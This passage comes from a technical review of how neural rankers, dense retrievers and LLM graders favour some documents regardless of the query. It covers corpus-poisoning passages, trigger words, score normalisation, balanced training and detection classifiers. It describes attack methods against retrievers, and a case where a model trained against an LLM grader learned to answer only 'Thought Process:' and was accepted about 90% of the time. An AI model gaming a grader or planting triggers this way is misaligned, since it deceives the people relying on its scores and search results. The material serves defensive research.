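| ANCE | labelled question-passage pairs | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DPR-nq | Natural Questions labels | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DPR-mul | labels from several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The passage inserted into Contriever's collection ranked in the top 20 for about 5,250 of the 6,980 MS MARCO test queries. Because the collection has 8.8 million passages, an average passage ranks in the top 20 for only about 0.016 of those queries.

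A single passage barely affected the other four retrievers. With 500 passages, each made for a group of similar questions, all five failed on at least half of the Natural Questions test set. But a passage made for a group can succeed by matching the group's subject, which is closer to keyword stuffing than to exploiting a preference that ignores the query. For example, one made for Contriever and a group of basketball questions contained "bulls" and "russell", a team and a player. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, used a more powerful search on nine retrievers and also found that covering very diverse queries took relatively many passages.

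None of the attack passages worked against BM25 in this test. Zhong and colleagues searched for passages with high BM25 scores over a group of queries, and got passages that repeated a word such as "what" fifty times.

A trigger has to work while the rest of the document stays in place, so it allows less freedom than a passage written from scratch. When Zhong and colleagues kept a fixed sentence at the start of the passage, its success rate with Contriever on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to 11.7%. A fixed trigger must also work on many documents, and this experiment used only one passage. Still, it shows that unrelated queries can share a large exploitable component in at least one dense retriever.

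### Why is Contriever so exposed?

Relevance labels can't explain Contriever's weakness to trigger words, because it learned without them. Training it further on MS MARCO nearly removed the weakness, at least for this search. Yet in Xion and Nejdl's experiments, the same kind of training gave Contriever a preference for machine-written text. Neither preference depends on the query, but training changed them in opposite directions, so they probably have different causes.

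The passages also failed to transfer between retrievers, with a success rate below 0.5% even between Contriever and Contriever-ms. If the passages exploited a document prior that both retrievers had learned, they should have worked on both. More likely, they exploit how one particular network happens to respond to text unlike anything in its training data.

Zhong and colleagues print six of their passages, and the one for a group of questions about who wrote or played on certain songs contains both "tornado" and "hurricane". In Wang and colleagues' cross-encoder results, "tornadoes" and "hurricane" were the most popular promoting tokens in the per-query lists. This overlap may well be chance, since the six passages contain several hundred tokens in total. If it isn't, it would be evidence against relevance labels as the source of those words' effect, because Contriever was trained without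 any.

Vector length explains much of what happened with Contriever. The inserted passages had much longer vectors than ordinary Wikipedia passages. Zhong and colleagues tried shortening every vector above a certain length, without changing its direction:

| Longest vector allowed | Questions with an inserted passage in the top 20 | Ordinary top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
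| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| All vectors made equally long | 0.0% | 49.8% |

The figures in the middle column are for a set of inserted passages, not just one. They probably overstate the importance of vector length, because the search produced these passages for a retriever that didn't limit length, and a new search might have made better use of direction. The last column also shows that length was useful for ordinary passages, or at least that a retriever trained with inner products loses accuracy without it.

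Ben-Tov and Sharif found the same connection across their nine retrievers. Those that used the inner product were more vulnerable than those that used cosine similarity, and the search worked better when it produced longer vectors. But the inner product can't be a sufficient cause, since Contriever-ms, ANCE and the two versions of DPR also use it. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't explain why some retrievers allow such long vectors and others don't.

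Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, they found that vulnerability was related to how evenly the vectors are spread. If vectors pointed in all directions equally, two random texts would have a cosine similarity near zero, typically within about 0.04 of it for vectors with 768 coordinates. In the retriever E5, random pairs of texts have high similarity, a property known as anisotropy. E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, whose vectors are spread more evenly. This agrees with the calculation for |*m*|, in which a central vector is closer to all the queries when the queries are more similar to each other.

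Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that the evidence for this link is only a correlation across a few retrievers. They also measured vulnerability here with queries about a single concept, such as Harry Potter, rather than unrelated queries. High similarity between random texts raises the scores of real passages too, so a central vector gains an advantage only if its score rises more than theirs. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest training retrievers to spread their vectors more evenly, which would test whether anisotropy is a cause of the vulnerability.

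### Does a longer vector mean a better passage?

A retriever could sensibly use the length of a passage's vector to represent the passage's quality regardless of the query, because making the vector 10% longer raises all its positive scores by 10%. Chang and colleagues tested this idea alongside their passage quality model, using vector lengths from TAS-B, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO.

Vector length was no better than chance for choosing which passages to remove from the collection. In the same removal test used for the quality model's ratings, starting with the shortest vectors allowed fewer passages to be removed than random choice did in six of eight comparisons, and the same number in the other two.

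With TAS-B itself as the search system, Chang and colleagues could remove a random 5% of passages and get equivalent results on the MS MARCO development queries, but they couldn't remove even the 5% with the shortest vectors without losing that equivalence. Some passages with short vectors must therefore rank near the top for some queries. If longer vectors gave passages a general advantage, the shortest ones would seldom rank that high, and removing them would do little harm.

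This doesn't contradict the results for Contriever. The vectors of ordinary passages might all be of similar length, so length may not help distinguish them, even if an artificial passage's vector reaches a length that no ordinary passage's does. The two experiments also used different retrievers.

Nor does it show that TAS-B lacks a document prior. The average score is

$$m\cdot d = |m|\,|d|\cos\theta$$

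where θ is the angle between the passage's vector and *m*. Chang and colleagues tested |*d*| alone, but a retriever could store quality in the angle instead. In the two-dimensional example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same length, but their average scores are 2 and 1. A better test would compute *m* · *d* for all 8.8 million passages and compare it with the ratings of the quality model. It would take one extra inner product per passage, and the retriever has already computed the passage vectors.

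### Rankers that read a whole list

Unlike cross-encoders and dense retrievers, many rankers built on large language models are listwise, meaning they take the query and a batch of passages together and output the passages in a new order. RankZephyr processes 20 passages at a time, and successive batches overlap by ten, so it needs nine batches to rerank 100 candidates.

Such a ranker has no fixed score *s*(*q*, *d*) to split into a document effect and an interaction, because a passage's place also depends on the other passages and the order in which they arrive. If *L* stands for the list of candidates in that order, the trigger effect has to become an average change in rank:

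$$\mathbb{E}_{q,d,L}\big[\,\text{rank}(d \mid q, L) - \text{rank}(d \oplus t \mid q, L')\,\big]$$

Here *L′* is the list after adding the trigger to *d*, and a positive value means the passage moved up. Unlike with a cross-encoder, the trigger could change the order of the *other* passages or move its own passage by changing that passage's position in the input.

Input order seems to matter. Parry and colleagues also used RankZephyr in their experiment with an added quality score. The score could affect only which passages reached the reranker and in what order. The table compares RankZephyr's nDCG@10 with the cross-encoder's, using the middle-sized quality model.

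| First stage | Reranker | Without quality score | With quality score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | cross-encoder | .7059 | .7106 | +.0047 |
| BM25 | RankZephyr | .6419 | .6770 | +.0351 |
| SPLADE | cross-encoder | .7685 | .7669 | −.0016 |
| SPLADE | RankZephyr | .6729 | .7264 | +.0535 |

When reranking BM25 results, RankZephyr gained seven times as much as the cross-encoder. Better candidates could explain part of both gains, but not RankZephyr's gain with SPLADE results. RankZephyr improved even more there, although the quality score left slightly fewer relevant passages among the top 100.

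Parry and colleagues link these gains to RankZephyr's sensitivity to the order of its input. They suggest that a first-stage system may deliver passages in an order unlike those in RankZephyr's training data, and that the quality score produces a more suitable order. Alternatively, the quality score may have replaced distracting passages with less distracting ones. This seems to explain part of the gains at most, since removing the lowest-rated 20% of passages from the collection raised RankZephyr's result after SPLADE only to .6934. Testing RankZephyr on the same 100 passages in both orders would separate the two explanations.

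The gains are also uncertain. Of the twelve comparisons for RankZephyr (two first stages, three quality models and two years of queries), only one was statistically significant. RankZephyr also had more room to improve than the cross-encoder, because it had lowered the score of SPLADE's ranking from .7258 to .6729.

This suggests that a trigger could affect RankZephyr's ranking indirectly, though it doesn't show that RankZephyr prefers certain passages regardless of the query. If a favoured word raises a document in the first-stage ranking, the document's position in the reranker's input changes, and some of the gain could survive even if the reranker has no preference for the word.

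Evidence on how large language models respond to a document's text is mixed. One reranker built on such a model showed no strong preference for machine-written text, but when Tamber and Lin tested language models as graders, an irrelevant sentence usually did less harm at the start of a document than at the end. A fixed trigger at the start may therefore work less well against these models than against BERT rankers.

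### Graders that accept almost nothing

Fixed strings can strongly affect language models in a related task, grading answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this while training a model to answer questions, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the grader. For each question, the grader decided whether the model's response matched a reference answer. Training collapsed, and the model ended up giving "Thought Process:" as its entire response to 94% of questions. The grader accepted about 90% of its responses.

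Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. They instructed general-purpose graders to reject incomplete answers, so every acceptance was an error.

| Grader | Average accepted | Highest for any string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 80.6% | 95.1% |
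| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These are all older models, and the figures may not hold for current ones. One fixed string gets a good grade for thousands of unrelated questions, as in a trigger effect, but a test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the cause is often different. They removed the question and gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer. The average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a harder set. If the string alone had earned the good grades, it should have worked without the question, just as a passage quality model can rate a passage without the query.

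They suggest that large graders solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. The grade would then hardly depend on the response. In the split used for rankers, this is a large query effect, not a document effect. A query effect can't change a ranking, but a grader accepts or rejects each response on its own, so a large enough query effect gets any response accepted. The same would apply to a language model that grades passages for relevance one at a time.

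This hypothesis doesn't explain all the results. Llama 3 70B accepted 89.1% of the empty responses on AIME, a set of olympiad-level problems, and a model of that generation is very unlikely to solve nearly all of them without writing out its working. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, removing the question reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The choice of string also matters for some graders. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted a comma 0.3% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. A grader that ignored the response would accept both equally often, so the string itself must affect the grade, as a favoured token affects a ranker's score.

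The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B had an average acceptance rate of 12.6%, which fell to 1.1% after another team trained it on 160,000 graded answers. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 negative examples, each containing only the first sentence of an answer, which typically announces a solution without giving one. This lowered the rate to 0.1%, while the grader's agreement with human judgments barely changed (kappa went from 0.91 to 0.90). The new examples included none of the ten test strings, so the model had learned to reject empty openings more generally.

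## Can a ranker be made to ignore these cues without getting worse?

Zhao and colleagues could train their grader to reject empty openings because an empty opening is never a good answer. A ranker's preference for certain documents is harder to remove because it is partly justified. A clear answer page satisfies more searchers than a page of menus, so a remedy has to weaken triggers without making ordinary search worse.

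### Subtracting the document's average score

The most direct remedy is to estimate a document's average score over *n* other queries and take it away:

$$s'(q,d) = s(q,d) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q'_i,\, d)$$

In this invented example, someone adds a trigger to a page of mortgage small print, which raises the page's score by three points for every query.

| Document | Score for "current mortgage rates" | Average over other queries | Difference |
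|---|---|---|---|
| Clear guide to mortgage rates | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Mortgage small print | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Small print with the trigger | 7 | 2 | 5 |

With ordinary scores, the trigger lifts the small print above the guide. After the subtraction it has no effect, because it raised the page's score for this query and its average score by the same three points. If it had added four points for this query and three on average, one point would have remained. That point is part of the interaction, which has to be kept because it also separates mortgage pages from yoga pages.

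However, the small print now beats the guide even without the trigger. The guide was ahead because it is a better page for queries in general, and the subtraction discarded that information. Subtracting only half the average doesn't solve the problem here, because the guide would score 5.25, which beats the plain small print (4.5) but not the version with the trigger (6).

For a dense retriever, the subtraction takes almost no extra computation. The document's average score is *m* · *d*, where *m* is the average query vector, so the corrected score is (*q* − *m*) · *d*, and the system only has to subtract *m* from each query vector. A cross-encoder needs a separate run for every query-document pair. With 1,000 reference queries, the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would take 8.8 billion runs, and every new or edited page would take another 1,000.

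Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, tested a close relative of this method on image search. They altered a picture slightly so that its vector moved towards the average of 100 caption vectors. On average, a picture altered in this way was the top result for 85.1% of 25,000 captions. The defence, query-bank normalisation, looks for pictures that rank high for a stored set of queries. It then adjusts a picture's score by its similarity to the stored queries it fits best. In logarithms, this is also a subtraction:

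$$\log \eta(q,d) = \beta\, s(q,d) - \log \sum_{k} e^{\beta\, s(q'_k,\, d)}$$

where β sets the strength of the correction. The altered picture no longer came first for any caption, though it stayed in the top ten for 12.2% of them. The right picture came first for 49.7% of captions, up from 10.9%. Without any altered picture in the collection, the correction raised this figure slightly, from 48.4% to 49.9%.

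The defence did not reduce accuracy, but this test could hardly have shown a reduction. Each of the 5,000 pictures is the right answer to exactly five captions, so no picture is more likely than another to be correct before the caption is considered. Web pages differ much more in how many searchers they satisfy.

The defence also failed against pictures aimed at a group of related captions. These pictures still ranked first for 95.3% of their target captions, compared with 100% without the defence, because few of the stored queries were on the same topic. A version of the defence that runs over 100 times faster left the general-purpose picture in the top ten for 45.2% of captions. Zhang and colleagues did not redesign their pictures to get around the defence, and they expect an attacker who did would have more success.

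Some rerankers built on large language models use a single blank query instead of a bank of real ones. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) scores documents by the attention they receive from the query, then subtracts the attention they receive when the query is "N/A". This adds about 30% to the computation. The method assumes that an ideal reranker would score all documents equally for a query with no content, which is true only if all documents are equally likely to be relevant before the query is known. Removing some of this attention, such as heavy attention to punctuation, does no harm. But a trigger may affect scores for "N/A" and real queries differently, in which case part of its effect would remain.

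A blank-query score also depends on the instruction in the prompt. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) therefore proposes subtracting only an adjustable fraction of the instruction's contribution. This takes one more run of the model. Both methods target the model's own biases rather than planted text.

### Subtracting one known preference

A narrower correction removes one property and leaves the rest of the document effect alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues did this for perplexity, which they believe explains why retrievers favour machine-written text:

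$$\tilde{s}(q,d) = s(q,d) - \hat\beta\, P_d$$

*P<sub>d</sub>* is the document's perplexity, and β̂ is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score, calculated from 128 training examples and their machine-written versions. A search system can compute perplexity in advance, so the correction adds little work at query time.

Across six retrievers and three collections, most losses in nDCG@3 were under two points out of 100. The largest was on a collection of coronavirus papers, where a BERT retriever fell from 53.7 to 45.9. The correction also overshot in places. On a collection of scientific papers, the retriever ANCE went from almost no preference (−1.6 on their bias measure) to a strong preference for human-written text (+26.3). The researchers had estimated β̂ on web search data, and that value evidently doesn't suit every collection.

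This correction would probably make word-list triggers *more* effective. β̂ is usually negative, so subtracting it can create a new cue by giving a bonus to unpredictable text, and a word list like "hinduism earthquakes childbirth tornadoes Wikipedia" is very unpredictable.

### Giving every document both labels

Instead of correcting the scores, developers can change the training data so that the ranker has no reason to learn a document prior. For each query and relevant passage, they would add the same passage with a query it doesn't answer and label that pair non-relevant. A model *g* that reads only the passage can't tell the two pairs apart, so its average loss on them is

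$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(g(d)) - \tfrac12 \log\big(1 - \sigma(g(d))\big) \;\ge\; \log 2$$

Whatever the model outputs, it will be right about one pair and wrong about the other, so the loss is lowest when σ(*g*(*d*)) is exactly one half.

The result is similar for losses that compare a positive with a negative. If every passage appears equally often as a positive and as a negative, the average of *g*(*d*<sup>+</sup>) − *g*(*d*<sup>−</sup>) is zero. The logistic loss is a convex function of this difference, so its average can't be lower than its value at zero, which is again log 2. The same argument gives a lower bound of 1 for the hinge loss. A ranker can get below these bounds only by using the query, so favoring words that are common in good passages, regardless of the query, doesn't help.

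The wrong queries have to be difficult. If the yoga passage is paired with a query about the boiling point of water, the ranker can reject the match by subject alone. A harder query is "can you do yoga while pregnant", which the passage seems likely to answer but doesn't. *DocReRank* (2025), which trains rerankers for search over page images, generates hard wrong queries for a given page. Its base model was trained on 60,000 positives with three such queries each and 60,000 with three ordinary hard negative pages each. Three wrong queries per page would still balance the data, because every page would be relevant in one example out of four, but the ordinary half isn't balanced, so the whole mixture isn't either. The generated queries show that the method is practical, but not that it protects against triggers.

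The closest evidence on whether ranking gets worse is Huang and colleagues' experiment with in-batch negatives, which nearly balance the data. The preference for machine-written text almost disappeared, but the retrievers also ranked less well. Some of that decline may be due to easier negatives rather than the missing prior.

Contriever learned without any relevance labels but is still vulnerable to trigger words, which suggests that balanced data can't fix everything. Balancing removes an incentive to learn these cues, but it doesn't control how a network responds to text unlike anything in its training data.

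It also doesn't remove the position cue, because answers still come early in the passages that answer the query. Rotating the training passages addresses that cue separately, though Hofstätter and colleagues found that it makes ranking slightly worse on ordinary passages.

### Training on altered documents

Adversarial training adds manipulated documents to the training data and teaches the model to score them correctly. It can remove a preference even when nobody understands the cause, but the training examples have to resemble later manipulations.

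*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) adds a loss term that rewards a ranker for staying stable when a document changes slightly. The paper reports improvements in both ranking quality and robustness, but leaves defence against other or unseen attacks to future work. A ranker that has learned to ignore one trigger word, such as "tornadoes", may still reward another.

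Ma, dos Santos and Arnold (2021), in *Contrastive Fine-tuning Improves Robustness for Neural Rankers*, took a different approach. They added a loss that compares the ranker's internal vectors for whole query-document pairs:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m + D(a, k^+) - D(a, k^-)\big)$$

Here *a* and *k*<sup>+</sup> are the vectors of two relevant pairs with different queries, *k*<sup>−</sup> is the vector of a non-relevant pair, *D* is distance and *m* is a margin. The loss pulls relevant pairs together and pushes non-relevant ones away. Average precision on new collections rose by up to 9 points out of 100. The ranker was also more robust to typos, changed punctuation and reworded queries. Ranking quality on the original collections stayed the same or improved slightly.

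These robustness tests all changed the query, whereas a trigger changes the document. The added loss might even strengthen a document prior, because it pulls together the vectors of relevant pairs from unrelated queries. Those pairs have little in common except a good match and whatever features good passages share, and the model could use either to bring the vectors closer.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports the most relevant result for query-independent manipulation. Its attack generates misleading documents without using any queries, fast enough to produce them in bulk for training. In preliminary results, training on these documents reduced the attack's success without harming retrieval. However, the attack creates complete documents for dense retrievers rather than adding a fixed string to other people's documents.

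Zhao and colleagues' grader is a more encouraging precedent, since it learned to reject strings that were not in its training data. But those strings were empty answers, which have an obvious feature in common. It isn't clear what feature "tornadoes", "childbirth" and "important" share that a ranker could learn to ignore.

*RobustMask* (2025) aims for a guarantee instead. The ranker scores many versions of a document, each with random words hidden, so an attacker's words affect only some of them. If each version hides 70% of the words, a five-word trigger would appear in full in only 0.2% of versions, though each word would appear in 30%. Words that match the query would be hidden just as often, which may reduce accuracy. *RobustMask* describes attacks that exploit the relation between a query and its candidates, but a guarantee that covers every change of up to a certain number of words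 should also cover fixed triggers, because it wouldn't depend on how the attacker chose the words.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of any defence against fixed, score-raising triggers in documents ranked by a cross-encoder. Such a test would need new queries as well as new triggers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) shows how to test on new queries. It optimises misleading documents on training queries and counts how often they succeed on held-out ones. The success rates vary widely between retrievers, so a defence that works for one may be unnecessary or insufficient for another.

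### Checking documents outside the ranker

A search system can also leave the ranker as it is and check documents separately. Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly built such a check for the promotional text in their insertion experiments. They trained a classifier on news passages labelled as propaganda or not, then applied it to short, overlapping windows of each document. The final score is

$$S(q,d) = \alpha\, s(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\Big(1 - \max_{w \in d} P(\text{promotion} \mid w)\Big)$$

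where *w* is a window and α sets the balance. (The printed formula takes the maximum of 1 − *P*, which would pick the least promotional window. The version here follows the stated purpose.)

The classifier caught 13.7% of the fixed promotional sentences when it read whole documents and 95.9% when it read them in windows. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 93.9% on a test set where guessing would give 50%. With windows, it caught only 49.1% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 had written to suit each document.

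Parry and colleagues then gave the rankers both the original documents and copies with GPT-3.5's sentences. The table shows nDCG@10 without and with the classifier.

| Ranker | Sentence at the start | Sentence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | .346 → .414 | .346 → .404 |
| monoT5 | .615 → .634 | .506 → .606 |
| ColBERT | .619 → .648 | .510 → .607 |
| Contriever | .535 → .589 | .471 → .567 |

These are best cases, because the researchers report the value of α that gave the highest nDCG@10. Every collection also contained altered copies, so the gains don't show how much the classifier would worsen rankings on an unaltered collection.

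For any query, the inserted sentences lowered a document's rank, but by less than they should have. A classifier for promotional language is unlikely to flag a trigger like "tornadoes". It would have to detect something else, such as words that don't fit their surroundings. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023), a benchmark for detecting manipulated documents, compares several candidate signals, including measures of spam, perplexity and grammatical acceptability. *Led to Mislead* notes that filters may catch trigger phrases because they look out of place. But perplexity measures have difficulty detecting the documents in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, even though those documents are nonsense.

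### Keeping the prior where someone can inspect it

Instead of removing the prior, a designer could move it out of the ranker. Parry, Lionis and colleagues propose a score with separate terms:

$$S(q,d) = s(q,d) + \sum_m \lambda_m u_m(d)$$

Each *u<sub>m</sub>* is a stored value for one property of the document, such as its quality, trustworthiness or freshness. If spammers learn to fake one of these values, an engineer can lower its weight. Parry and colleagues also suggest training a prior to correct a fixed ranker's consistent errors, although they ask what happens when those errors stop being consistent. They tested the effect on ranking quality but not on manipulation.

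A separate quality prior protects against triggers only if the ranker has no prior of its own. Adding a quality term to an ordinary cross-encoder leaves its preference for "tornadoes" in place. It is more promising to train the ranker on balanced data, where learning a prior would do little to reduce its training loss, and add an explicit prior based partly on evidence that a page's author can't write, such as links from other sites. A quality model that uses only the text could also favour particular tokens, but these would be easier to find, because one could add a word to thousands of passages and rescore them without choosing any queries.

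### What is the prior worth?

A retriever can evidently rank well without a strong bias toward machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* argues that there is a built-in trade-off, with better retrievers being more biased, but its own results don't support this very well. On the 2019 TREC queries, coCondenser had the smallest bias of the six retrievers and the second-best ranking quality. On the coronavirus papers, ANCE had both the smallest bias and the best ranking quality.

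For document priors in general, the trade-off is harder to avoid, and it depends on how much manipulation there is. Suppose that keeping the prior adds *g* to nDCG@10 on an ordinary query and that a trigger exploiting it costs *c*. If *r* is the share of queries with a successful trigger among the candidates, keeping the prior pays as long as

$$(1-r)\,g > r\,c \quad\text{or}\quad r < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

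As a rough illustration, suppose *g* is 0.0375, the largest average gain BM25 got from a separate quality model across the 2019 and 2020 TREC results. Suppose *c* is 0.32, the loss when an irrelevant passage is ranked first, above three useful ones with grades 3, 2 and 1. The prior is then worth keeping until triggers succeed on about 10% of queries. *g* is unknown for a cross-encoder's internal prior, and a smaller value would lower that threshold.

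The share *r* also depends on the ranker. Nobody benefits from adding "tornadoes" to a page while search engines ignore the word, so *r* will be close to zero in any collection made before the ranker existed. Once a widely used ranker ranks pages higher for containing the word, and site owners find out, *r* can rise without changing the ranker's score on the old test collection.
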